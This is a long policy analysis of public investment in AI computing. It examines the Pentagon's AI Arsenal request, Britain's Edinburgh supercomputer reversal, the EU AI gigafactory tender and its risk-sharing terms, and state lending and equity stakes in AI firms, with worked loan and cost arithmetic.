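The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has compared AI to the Manhattan Project, but he justified these machines by their uses in science and defence, from fusion power to the care of nuclear weapons. He hoped that within five to eight years AI would help turn most cancers into manageable conditions. That is a bold forecast, but scientists could make a good deal of progress towards this goal with AI well short of general AI. A month later the administration made the national laboratories' supercomputers the basis of its Genesis Mission.

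In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with the frontier labs OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The four ceilings total $800 million, less than 2 per cent of the AI Arsenal request. Newspapers reported the ceilings, but the department committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement, and could decide on the rest after seeing some results.

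Some of these relationships grew quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial models, starting with Google's. Its relationship with Anthropic broke down because the Pentagon wanted to use its suppliers' models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and early court rulings conflicted.

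The dispute shows that even with the Arsenal's $30 billion of computers, the department would depend on a few companies for the best models to run on them. A disagreement over terms could cut it off from one of those models within weeks. Using several suppliers protects against this better than owning hardware does, and it costs much less.

### Edinburgh's machine, shelved and revived

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh as the site of an exascale supercomputer, one that can do a billion billion calculations a second. It was to be about 50 times as powerful as ARCHER2, the national machine Edinburgh already ran. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project, along with £500 million for AI computing. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. By then the university had spent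 £31 million on a building for the machine.

In June 2025 the same Labour government promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Scientists' need for it had hardly changed in ten months. The existing machine, ARCHER2, was older, but researchers wanted the new one for much the same work, such as modelling the climate and designing drugs and aircraft.

The main change was in the government's finances. In October 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, rewrote the fiscal rules so that the state could borrow more for investment. The spending review of June 2025 then set capital budgets for several years, which made it easier for ministers to commit to a large, slow project. By then Labour also had its own AI policy. In January 2025 it had accepted Matt Clifford's recommendation to expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030, and leaving Edinburgh without a new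 machine would have seemed inconsistent with that pledge.

Ministers did not cite forecasts of general AI as a reason for either decision. Expectations of AI rose between August 2024 and June 2025, which may have made the Treasury more willing to spend, but a change in borrowing rules is enough to explain the reversal.

The twentyfold pledge concerns a different kind of computing, and the units make the two hard to compare. The government's compute roadmap of July 2025 expressed the pledge as a rise from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and AI exaflops count low-precision calculations, which are good enough for training models but not for simulating the weather. Isambard-AI, the £225 million machine that opened in Bristol that month with 5,448 Nvidia chips, is rated at 21 AI exaflops but reaches only about 0.2 exaflops on the standard test for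 scientific supercomputers.

Britain could meet the target with about 109,000 chips like Isambard-AI's. If the chips available in 2029 were four times as fast, it would need only about 27,000. Waiting would therefore let the government buy fewer chips, but delaying every purchase would mean losing three or four years of research.

Ministers have partly allowed for this. In June 2026 they promised £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due in 2030, with the chips bought in two rounds. The sum is the same as for Edinburgh's machine, but the later date and the emphasis on AI suggest that this one is separate.

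### Who forecast the demand

| Purchase | Who estimated the need | Period | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI Arsenal | The department, without publishing a figure | None stated | None in the budget overview |
| Energy Department machines | The department and its laboratories | Through the 2020s | Annual reports on the laboratories' existing machines |
| Frontier lab contracts | Nobody in advance; the department pays as work proceeds | About a year at first | None published with the contracts |
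| Edinburgh supercomputer | An independent review in 2023 | About a decade | Service reports on ARCHER2 |
| UK twentyfold pledge | Matt Clifford, for the government | To 2030 | None attached to the pledge |

The Department of War could have been more specific. In the attachment that contains the three AI lines, it gives quantities for most of its missiles and aircraft. It wants 373 interceptors for its THAAD missile defence system for $4.8 billion, or about $12.8 million each, so a senator can question both the quantity and the price. The $29.5 billion line is six times larger and has no quantity. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the number and location of the machines could be useful to an enemy, but the department publishes how many interceptors it is buying, which an enemy would also like to know.

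CSIS found the same problem across the reconciliation request. About 70 per cent of the money would go to defence-wide accounts, with little public information on what it would pay for. This gives the secretary's office flexibility and makes it harder for Congress to oversee the spending.

A government can publish this kind of information, as Argonne and Oak Ridge do when they report each year how much of their main supercomputers' available time researchers used. Scientists also compete for that time, so the department can see how much they requested but did not get. Unmet requests are better evidence of need than heavy use, because people will fill free computing time with work that is barely worth doing.

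The demand estimate for Edinburgh came from people who would not be selling the computers. The 2023 review, led by the AI researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, recommended an exascale machine and, separately, at least 3,000 advanced accelerators for AI research. Ghahramani was a vice-president of research at Google, which rents out computing power, but the review drew on evidence from universities and industry. Its figure for accelerators was also small enough to check against the number of researchers asking for them. Clifford's twentyfold figure is harder to check, since British universities might use ten or fifty times as much computing.

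The Pentagon could settle much of the argument about its request with usage figures it probably already has, since its claim that the scattered clusters are inefficient implies that somebody has looked at how they are used. If the clusters are idle most of the time, it could combine them before buying more. The case for tens of billions of dollars becomes much stronger, whatever anyone believes about general AI, if they are full and staff are waiting days for their jobs to run.

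## Promising to buy computing time: the EU's AI gigafactories

The Pentagon asked Congress for $29.5 billion for AI computers without specifying how many. The EU has published a minimum size for its AI gigafactories, so a reader can trace a forecast from the law to the terms of a contract and check the arithmetic.

### From a recital to 75,000 processors

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons for a law. In recital 6 of the gigafactory regulation, the Council of the European Union wrote that the next frontier models are "expected to require" sites with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factories. It did not name anyone who expects this or cite a study.

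In July 2026 the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, set minimum capacities for the gigafactories. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) require at least 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 100,000 for a large one. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The minimums are slightly more than three and four times the capacity of the benchmark, the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

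In its April 2025 plan, the European Commission gave a figure of 25,000 processors for its best AI factories and called for sites with over 100,000. Dividing 100,000 by 25,000 gives exactly the ratio in the law. The ratio therefore looks like a target the Commission had already chosen, divided by what Europe already had, rather than an estimate of what the next models will need.

The tender also changed the unit, from "the most advanced AI processors" in the law's recital to the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. If a chip on sale in 2028 has the computing power of five H100s (an invented figure), 15,000 of them would meet the minimum of 75,000 H100s. EuroHPC JU uses the H100 only as a unit of measurement and gives higher marks to bidders who propose the latest chips, but the minimum stays fixed as chips improve.

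Developers' largest training runs have grown roughly fivefold a year, a rate at which a fourfold increase takes about ten months (log 4 / log 5 ≈ 0.86 years). Part of that growth comes from better chips and longer runs, so the machines themselves need not grow as fast. Even so, the gigafactories will probably not reach full size before 2029, and by then a threshold based on a 2025 machine will be a poor measure of the frontier.

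### How the threshold compares with private sites

JUPITER is large by public standards. In November 2026 it was still among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That ranking uses a scientific benchmark, and the companies with the largest AI sites mostly don't enter those sites.

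Electrical power gives a better comparison. EuroHPC JU expects a medium full-size gigafactory to support at least 120 megawatts of computing equipment, and a large one at least 150. SpaceX plans a six-gigawatt campus in Arizona, forty times the larger figure, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026). The campus is still only a plan, and SpaceX needs a county permit and a power contract. In July 2025, Anthropic forecast that training a single frontier model in 2027 would take about 13 times the power of a large gigafactory. Anthropic had a reason to choose high numbers, but even a quarter of its figure would exceed the power of three large gigafactories.

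If frontier models need much larger sites, as stated in recital 6, these sites are probably too small to train the frontier models of 2029. They could still be very useful for other work, and EuroHPC JU seems to be buying mainly for that. At medium sites, half of the public computing time in the first contract is for platforms on which scientists and developers build and adapt models. The other half is for ready-made services, such as models that a town hall or a small firm can use without AI specialists. At large sites the split is 60 to 40. A public body that wants to train one very large model has no firm right to the whole machine, because the operator only has to make its best efforts to free the processors in a single block.

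Without the sentence about frontier models, the most obvious change to the tender would be to the minimum size. Town halls and small firms would still want the services.

### How the purchase commitment works

EuroHPC JU chose to promise to buy computing time instead of owning part of the equipment, which the regulation would also have allowed. The promise works as follows:

1. A consortium of companies wins the tender with a price per processor-hour and signs a framework contract of up to six and a half years, together with a first purchase contract.
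2. The consortium raises all the money, builds the site and installs the first processors within 18 months. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion of investment.
3. EuroHPC JU audits the site.
4. Once the site has passed, the EU and the participating states pay for their computing time in instalments over five years.
5. If money becomes available in the next EU budget, they sign further contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

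For each site, the EU promises a fixed sum or the regulation's 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, whichever is lower.

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money committed now | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
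| EU money that depends on the next budget | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |

Including the member states' matching share, the firm public commitment is about €2 billion, a fifth of the €10 billion reported in headlines. The news agency Agence Europe noted that the first phase of a medium site only has to equal Europe's largest existing AI factory. The EU has therefore not yet committed any money to reaching the "three to four times" figure in recital 6.

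The €4 billion is also a maximum, and the EU may pay less. A large site would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment for 17 per cent of the equipment cost to come to €1 billion. That is more than EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate for an entire gigafactory, buildings included, so the EU will pay less than the maximum unless the large sites grow well past that minimum.

A promise to buy later can raise money now because lenders care most about what a borrower earns in a bad year, and income from a signed government contract does not depend on whether AI start-ups prosper. In return, EuroHPC JU expects bidders to offer the public low prices. It also leaves the risk of building late or badly with the consortium, since public payments start only when the site works. This risk matters because few European companies have built anything of this size. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories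 Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides from June, a bidder needs to have built and run only one 5-megawatt AI site in the previous three years, a thirtieth of the power of a large gigafactory.

### Who loses if the customers do not come

Suppose a medium site opens with €600 million of computing equipment. At the rate Epoch AI uses for servers, the consortium has to earn about €144 million a year to recover that cost. The building, electricity and staff bring the total to €200 million a year. These costs are invented, but the public payments follow the tender. The EU and the host state together pay €200 million over five years, or €40 million a year. If the consortium sells computing time at cost, the EU and the host state get a fifth of the site's capacity. To cover its costs, the consortium has to sell other customers the remaining €160 million of computing time each year.

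If those customers buy only half of that, the consortium loses €80 million a year. The public authorities still pay €40 million and receive the computing time they ordered, so at first they lose nothing. If the consortium then goes bankrupt, its shareholders and lenders bear most of the loss. The authorities should be able to stop paying for a service they no longer receive, but their researchers would have to find computing time elsewhere.

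Taxpayers can lose in two other ways. Public users may not want the time either, which would leave the authorities with up to €200 million of idle capacity at this site and about €2 billion across all seven. The authorities have also agreed their price in advance, so they would overpay if demand collapsed and the market price fell. If the market price halved, they would be paying €40 million a year for time they could buy elsewhere for €20 million. If demand boomed instead, they would have a guaranteed share at the agreed price while other buyers paid more.

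The public share of the loss is therefore much smaller than with an outright purchase, and officials know the limit before they sign. But the public gets only five years of computing time and owns none of the equipment at the end.

### What the phases protect

Splitting the money into phases limits what the EU can lose if its forecast of demand is wrong. This works best if officials can see how the first phase went before they commit to the second, but the timetable makes that difficult.

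The next EU budget starts in January 2028. A consortium that signs in the middle of 2027 and takes the full 18 months will open its site at the end of 2028, so the EU could sign the expansion contracts before the site opens. Under the regulation, the company hosting a gigafactory must report every January on how much of the EU's computing time users took up in the previous year. For this site, the first report on a full year would arrive in January 2030.

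EuroHPC JU has made the expansion conditional on the new budget and on the consortium meeting its contractual obligations. Neither condition directly measures demand for computing time. A consortium could meet every technical target while most of its processors sat idle, and one with a long waiting list could miss out because governments had spent the money on something else.

In the second phase, the tender caps the price the public pays for each unit of computing performance at the consortium's original bid. Computing usually gets cheaper, so a cap at the 2026 price may save little by 2029. Any further protection on price has to come from competition between bidders, since EuroHPC JU scores their prices for the whole contract.

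The phases also shift risk onto the companies. Bidders must present a binding plan for reaching full size, but the public money for the expansion is only an estimate. A medium site needs roughly 15 to 30 megawatts when it opens and 120 after expansion, so a consortium has to secure land and a grid connection for several times the power it can be sure of using. Lenders will probably charge more because of that risk.

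### Whose demand, and how much of it

The think tank Open Future argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that American cloud companies may end up as the gigafactories' main customers. Bidders must show that they will have customers, for example with letters of intent, but those customers need not be European. EuroHPC JU expressly allows the largest cloud companies to buy a big block of a site's capacity and resell it, and exempts the services they sell from most of its sovereignty rules. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for about 65 per cent of European data centre demand by 2028.

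A hospital that rented AI from an American cloud company inside a gigafactory would depend on that company much as it does today. EuroHPC JU has kept some safeguards. A company under EU control must lead each consortium, staff inside the EU must run the core systems, and the operator must screen users across the whole site, including the cloud companies' customers. Bidders also need plans to attract more European customers and to run a European software system within four years of opening.

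A ten-year contract with Microsoft would make a gigafactory much safer to lend to, and so less likely to fail and leave its public users without computing time, but it would also fill the site with the customers whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories and presses EuroHPC JU to put European sovereignty first when choosing between bids. The forum's members would benefit from that choice, though they would also be among the users who lose out if a site closes for lack of a large customer.

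Open Future also objects that the EU chose the size of the gigafactories before it knew the demand. If European companies turn out to want many small models that are cheap to run, several medium-sized data centres would serve them better. Open Future adds that building very large sites steers European developers towards the kind of AI that needs them.

The Commission argues that Europe cannot wait for demand to appear. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). European leaders worry that foreign governments could use the supply of technology as a weapon. If companies wait for customers before building, those customers will sign with American clouds in the meantime and may find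 it hard to leave. Eighteen member states have agreed to take part in the public purchase, which the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* describes as an anchor for much larger private investment.

That is a reasonable case for a first phase, which would add 220,000 H100-equivalents across seven countries or more. It is weaker for the expansion to 600,000, because by then officials could look at how the first sites had done. According to a June Commission report that McNeil cites, electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. High costs help to explain why private companies have not built these sites unaided, but they also give customers who are free to choose a reason to buy computing time elsewhere. The best evidence would be how full Europe's 19 existing AI factories are and how many requests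 they turn away.

### The bids

EuroHPC JU originally wanted bids by 12 November 2026. It did not get a complete set, because it kept moving the deadline, which it extended in October to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in its headline that no offers had arrived, but that was three weeks before the original deadline, and companies tend to submit large bids just before they are due.

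On 5 November the deadline for medium sites moved again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed the extra time to complete their national budgets and commit their share. Anyone who had already bid had to resubmit. For large sites, EuroHPC JU at first kept to 3 December, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) then reported, from unnamed sources, a further extension to 30 December to give bidders more time. If that report is correct, neither competition had closed by early December, and the EU had chosen no sites. The Commission still hopes to announce winners in early 2027.

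The delays contrast with the enthusiasm of 2025. That September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the private sector's response to the gigafactories "overwhelming", and Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU raised the number of sites to seven because of this response. But expressing interest costs a company almost nothing, whereas a bid commits it to raising billions, so the number and quality of bids will be much better evidence of whether investors share the EU's view of demand. There could still be few bids for other reasons, since some companies cannot finish theirs until a government has promised its share.

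Three groups have made their plans public:

- **Spain.** The Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing want to build a large site.
- **The Nordic and Baltic countries.** Nokia, Telia, Skeleton and the cloud firms Nscale and Verda plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. They have not yet chosen the Swedish location. Under EuroHPC JU's rules, at least one of the sites must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself.
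- **The Czech Republic.** The telecoms company České Radiokomunikace (CRA) wants to expand a data centre it is already building near Prague.

Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that CRA's regulatory lead complained that yet another unexpected delay looked unprofessional. CRA can also name two prospective customers, Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts. That could fill the first phase of a medium site but probably not the expansion.

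Multiverse is also a member of the Spanish consortium, and its agreement with CRA includes an investment of over a billion crowns (about €40 million). A company may have good reasons to rent computing time in two countries. But if both bidders count the same firm as evidence of demand, EuroHPC JU will have to check how much computing time that firm would buy if both sites opened.

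## Development banks, state loans and shares in AI companies

The consortia bidding to build gigafactories have to raise billions of euros, and some will ask publicly owned banks for loans. A bank has less reason than a minister to care how important AI might become, because it earns the same interest whether the borrower does well or spectacularly well, and it can lose most of what it lent if the borrower fails. It therefore mainly has to judge whether a data centre could keep up its repayments in a bad year.

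### How a lender appraises a data centre

A lender to a data centre that rents out accelerators estimates how many hours of computing customers will buy and at what price, subtracts the cost of electricity, staff and maintenance, and compares what is left with the repayments.

Suppose a site with 25,000 accelerators costs €1.5 billion, and a public bank lends €1 billion of that (all figures in this example are invented). A year has 8,760 hours, so the site can sell at most 219 million accelerator-hours. If customers rent the accelerators 75 per cent of the time at €2.20 an hour, the site takes in about €361 million a year. Running it costs €101 million, which leaves €260 million.

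The bank charges 5 per cent over ten years, with equal yearly payments. The capital recovery factor that Epoch AI applies to servers also works for loans. Here it is about 0.13, so the borrower pays about 13 per cent of the loan, or €130 million, each year. The site's income after running costs is twice that, which gives a debt service coverage ratio of 2. If the price fell to about €1.40 an hour, the ratio would be 1 and all income after running costs would go to the bank.

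If the €260 million left after running costs halved, the site could still just repay the bank, but its owners would get nothing and could not save for new chips. It would be worse if the price halved, because electricity and staff would cost as much as before. The site would take in €181 million, have €80 million left after running costs, and fall €50 million short of its repayments every year.

This would happen even if the price fell by 20 per cent a year. The site would cover its third payment with less than €1 million to spare, then fall about €45 million short on its fourth. Prices can fall this fast even while demand for AI is booming, because customers will pay less for an hour on an old chip once better ones are on sale.

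### A ten-year loan for five-year chips

After five years of full payments, the borrower still owes about €561 million, and the chips may need replacing. If income has held up, the borrower has had about €130 million left over each year, and the total of €650 million could pay for new chips unless the owners have taken it as dividends. If income halved at the start, the borrower has saved nothing, and the bank has to either lend more for new chips or sell the old ones, along with the building and the grid connection, at whatever price it can get.

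A cautious bank can insist on a shorter loan, but repaying €1 billion over four years would take €282 million a year, more than the site earns even when things go well. The €130 million a year that the site can comfortably afford would repay a four-year loan of only about €460 million, so the owners would have to find the other €540 million. A shorter loan therefore shifts the risk that the chips age quickly from the bank to the owners.

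Private lenders are also careful about what they lend against. TXF's *AtlasEdge closes €1.2bn data centre financing* (2026) reports a seven-year facility for expanding data centres. Lenders have committed €738 million and may add €500 million later. When financing GPUs, lenders look for borrowers with customers. EU Startups' *London's Nscale signs €1.1 billion debt facility to deploy large-scale GPU clusters* (2026) describes a loan that the British cloud company Nscale will draw in stages to buy equipment for its customer contracts.

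### Where general AI enters the calculation

A forecast of general AI could raise or lower a lender's estimates of the hours sold, the price and the useful life of the chips. If general AI arrived in 2030 and ran on existing hardware, companies would compete for accelerators and even old ones would earn well. But the same progress could bring better chips that make the old ones uneconomic, or models that need far less hardware. A lender would therefore have to guess the price of an accelerator-hour even if it knew when general AI would arrive.

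The forecast also matters much less to a lender than to a shareholder. Over ten years the bank in the example collects €295 million in interest, even if general AI makes the site ten times as profitable. If the bank borrows at 3 per cent, it keeps about €118 million of that. If the borrower fails after the fifth payment and the bank recovers a fifth of what it is owed, the bank loses about €449 million of principal, nearly four times its profit if the loan is repaid in full. An optimistic forecast can justify the loan only by lowering the expected risk of failure, whereas for a shareholder it also raises the expected value of success.

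### What European lenders have approved

In July 2026 the European Investment Bank listed the best-known European proposal, a €1 billion loan for Mistral's computing project, as "under appraisal", a stage before its board decides. The EIB says it wants to correct underinvestment by European companies, which it attributes to high upfront costs and uncertainty about future demand and how long the equipment will remain economic. It does not mention general AI.

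The EIB is therefore offering to lend because of the same uncertainties that could stop the borrower from repaying. Lending makes sense if private investors hold back because they cannot charge for some of the benefits, such as keeping hospital data under European control, but less sense if they hold back because they expect to lose money. Both situations would look like underinvestment, so the bank needs its own estimate of demand to tell them apart.

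Mistral has also raised some private money. The law firm Linklaters, which advised the lenders, reports that seven banks, including the French state's investment bank Bpifrance, lent $830 million for a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia accelerators. That is about $60,000 per accelerator, including installation and running costs. The loan is "limited recourse", so if repayments stop, the banks can claim the project's equipment and income but little else that Mistral owns.

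The site's customers are therefore very important, and they include Mistral, which will train its own models there. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* describes the company as unlikely to make a profit any time soon. If Mistral ran out of money, the site would lose a large customer, and the banks would own thousands of accelerators just when one fewer European company was competing for computing time.

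The EIB has made even less of a commitment to the gigafactories, whose public customers will pay only for computing time. In a December 2025 agreement with the European Commission, it promised advice and "possible financing" and said it would explore loans (EIB, 2025). The announcement says that gigafactories will train very large models for breakthroughs in medicine, clean technology and space. Eight months earlier, the Commission had invoked AI that matches human abilities, but the bank's announcement does not.

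The EIB's totals for innovation are much larger than its approvals for AI computing. Its TechEU programme is to provide €70 billion by 2027, and by its own count it provided €22.4 billion of financing for innovation in 2025, but both figures cover far more than AI. Its boards approved €7.9 billion in June 2026, and the summary by EIB (2026) mentions AI only in connection with support for investment funds that back it and other advanced technology. In May, the EIB was still appraising a further €1.5 billion to help banks improve their IT, including AI for credit scoring (EIB, *TECH EU AI & CYBERSECURITY FOR EUROPEAN BANKS*, 2026).

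The EIB's earlier data-centre lending was small. In September 2023 it approved a €25 million contribution to a €240 million programme for data centres in France (EIB, 2023). It justified another data-centre loan by saying that investors were building too few secure sites that could guarantee Europe's control of its data, a reason that does not depend on expectations of general AI.

The Nordic Investment Bank, which eight Nordic and Baltic states own, has signed its loan to Verda. The bank cites growing demand for computing power and wants to reduce dependence on cloud companies from outside Europe, but it does not mention general AI. The loan covers only a sixth of the project's cost, so other lenders and the owners bear most of the risk. It runs for four years, so Verda should have repaid it before the chips wear out or become obsolete.

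### Korea's growth fund

South Korea has approved much more. Its National Growth Fund, run from an office at the state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB), is to provide 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) over five years to industries such as AI, chips and biotechnology. By 28 May 2026 it had approved 12.5 trillion won, about 8 per cent of the total, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*. This put the fund on schedule to meet the KDB chairman's target of 30 trillion won for the year.

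Some of that money went to projects that have little to do with AI, including a vaccine maker. The AI approvals include 800 billion won for FuriosaAI and 250 billion won for Rebellions, both AI chip designers. The Korea Times (2026) reports another 400 billion won for shares in a national AI computing centre. Digital Today's *National AI computing centre to get Public Growth Fund investment* says the centre will have 15,000 accelerators. The fund also put 100 billion won into Upstage, which builds language models, alongside 30 billion from KDB and 430 billion from private investors.

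The Korean government wants to localise the AI supply chain "from chips to models", as Digital Today puts it, and to secure "sovereign AI". It would have both aims even if general AI were twenty years away. The fund could lose heavily on its chip companies if foreign rivals stay ahead, whatever happens with general AI.

Low-interest loans make a good project more profitable but do little for one that has lost its customers. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), the fund lends to large facilities and research projects at about 2 per cent. At that rate the €1 billion loan in the example would cost €111 million a year, a saving of €18 million. But if the price of computing halved, the site would still be €32 million short every year.

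In high-risk projects the public money also takes the "subordinated" position, so it absorbs losses before private investors do. If a 560 billion won investment included 130 billion of subordinated public money and lost a quarter of its value (140 billion), the public would lose all 130 billion and private investors would lose 10 billion. (The amounts match the Upstage investment, but the terms are an illustration.) The arrangement attracts private investors, but it also makes their participation weaker evidence of the project's quality.

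The Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) criticises KDB and the big financial groups for looking more at a company's finances than at its technology when they find projects. The criticism is fair, since a young company with excellent engineers may have weak finances. But officials who give more weight to technology also rely more on their beliefs about where it is going, so a forecast of general AI can influence a decision without appearing in the loan documents.

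KDB's chairman said in January that investment demand had already exceeded 150 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Park Sangjin, KDB Chairman*. That shows that Korean companies want cheap public money, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone will pay for what they build with it.

### China and lenders to poorer countries

In 2025 China set up a twenty-year guidance fund, which uses state money to attract other investors to industries that the government favours. Chinese officials expected it to raise one trillion yuan ($138 billion), mostly from local governments and private investors, so the figure is not comparable to a sum that a lender has approved. The fund covers other advanced technologies as well as AI, although a student essay in the Hamiltonian Journal, an American foreign-policy magazine, presents it as a commitment to frontier AI.

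China's three policy banks, which lend to support state policy, moved faster than the guidance fund. By the end of October 2025 they had put 500 billion yuan of capital into projects in several fields, including AI. That money was more firmly committed than the guidance fund's trillion yuan, but the total does not show how much went to AI. The fund's twenty-year term is less suited to a government in a hurry than to one that wants to build up industries whether general AI comes in 2030 or 2045.

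The World Bank has encouraged poorer countries to start with "small AI", meaning cheap tools that run on ordinary phones and laptops. Its private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, agreed in 2025 to lend $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres in several African countries. Raxio mainly rents out space for its customers' own servers, so its income depends much more on the general growth of online services than on the hourly price of renting AI chips.

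In December 2025 the African Development Bank estimated that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's economy by 2035. The estimate depends on businesses and farmers having the electricity, data and training to use AI, and it does not require general AI. It is not a commitment to fund any project.

### The Pentagon's loan office

The Department of War's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies that supply things the military needs. In April 2026 the department asked Congress for $20 billion to support up to $200 billion in loans. The request was part of the reconciliation package, which had not passed by early December. The request mentions critical technologies and supply chains but not AI.

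The $20 billion is a "credit subsidy". Under American budget rules, an agency that makes a loan sets aside the amount it expects the government to lose over the life of the loan, mainly through defaults. Setting aside $20 billion for $200 billion of loans implies an expected loss of about 10%.

An optimistic forecast could have the most effect on American lending here. If officials expected to lose 20 cents on each dollar lent to data centres, $1 billion of subsidy would support $5 billion of loans. If they believed that general AI would keep the sites full, they might expect to lose only 5 cents, and the same $1 billion would support $20 billion. The public's exposure would be four times as large, although Congress had approved the same subsidy.

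The Pentagon also asked for $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would buy stakes in fields that include AI hardware, quantum computing, energy and minerals. It wants Congress to pay into the fund once, after which the fund would rely on its returns and on money from selling or leasing government assets. That plan needs early investments to pay off, which is hard to achieve with technologies that the department itself says take a long time to develop.

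Neither request uses general AI as a justification, but the student essay in the Hamiltonian Journal does. It says that America is in a race with China for general AI and that private lenders cannot price the risks of power stations and data centres over long enough periods, so the government should "underwrite the infrastructure risk". It proposes a National AGI Consortium with mostly private members on its board. The companies would match federal money, which the government would release as milestones were met, and Congress would have to renew the scheme every five years.

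The essay's best evidence is Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers that the government helped to fund from 1987. Companies put in $863 million and the government about $870 million. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money, which is rare for a subsidised body. But Sematech paid for shared research on making chips, a product with established customers, and the companies risked their own money, about half the total. A state that guarantees loans for data centres takes on the risk that the price of computing will fall. Private lenders already finance sites that have signed customers, so the guarantees would mostly add sites without them.

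### Britain buys shares

An expectation of general AI matters more for buying shares than for lending, because shareholders gain if a company becomes enormously valuable. The British government's Sovereign AI fund has £500 million and invests between £1 million and £10 million at a time on the same terms as private investors, according to its *Backing British AI Startups*. The fund also offers fast visas, public contracts and up to a million hours on the country's AI supercomputers.

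The fund's pitch to founders does not mention general AI, and the fund's size suggests that ministers are not trying to build it. A million accelerator-hours would keep 114 accelerators busy for a year, but a gigafactory with 100,000 accelerators would use them up in ten hours. The fund is looking for chip designs, new kinds of model that need less computing, AI for medicine and science, and ways to test AI systems. It could back fifty companies at £10 million each, so the failure of any one would cost little.

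The forecast may still affect what Britain pays for shares. Private investors value AI start-ups partly on the chance that AI will become far more capable, so a fund that invests on market terms pays more when they are optimistic. If investors lost confidence in general AI, the whole portfolio would probably lose value at once, including companies that sell useful software to hospitals. The state can limit the loss by spreading its purchases over several years, because it would then buy some of its shares after any crash.

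### Shares for the American public

In the United States, politicians have discussed taking much larger stakes in companies that are trying to build general AI. President Trump confirmed on 5 June 2026 that his administration was considering a plan in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner" in AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for over a year. Under the idea they discussed, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which could pay dividends to households. OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April.

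Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that went much further and would require AI companies to hand over half of their shares. He argues that the companies built their models from the work of writers, artists and other creators, so the public should own part of the result. Trump said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics.

Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible participants, though Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out". Trump was still exploring the idea on 22 June, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed an early July Financial Times report that Altman had suggested 5 per cent from each leading company. Commentators were still debating a proposal in late August, and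 no company appears to have handed over any shares since.

The case for the fund is strongest if general AI arrives. AI that did most intellectual work could shift a great deal of income from workers to the owners of AI companies, and publicly owned shares would then be worth the most when many households needed the money. If general AI never came, the public would still hold some ordinary shares and would have lost almost no money, because the shares were donated. A government that had made a loan or bought a supercomputer on the same forecast could lose some of what it spent.

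The public would gain less than the president suggested when he promised that it "will become very rich". A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. For 5 per cent stakes to be worth $10,000 for each American, the companies would need a combined value of about $68 trillion, more than twice what the American economy produces in a year. Even people who expect general AI soon disagree about whether the labs would keep that much of the value it creates, since competition could pass most of it to customers.

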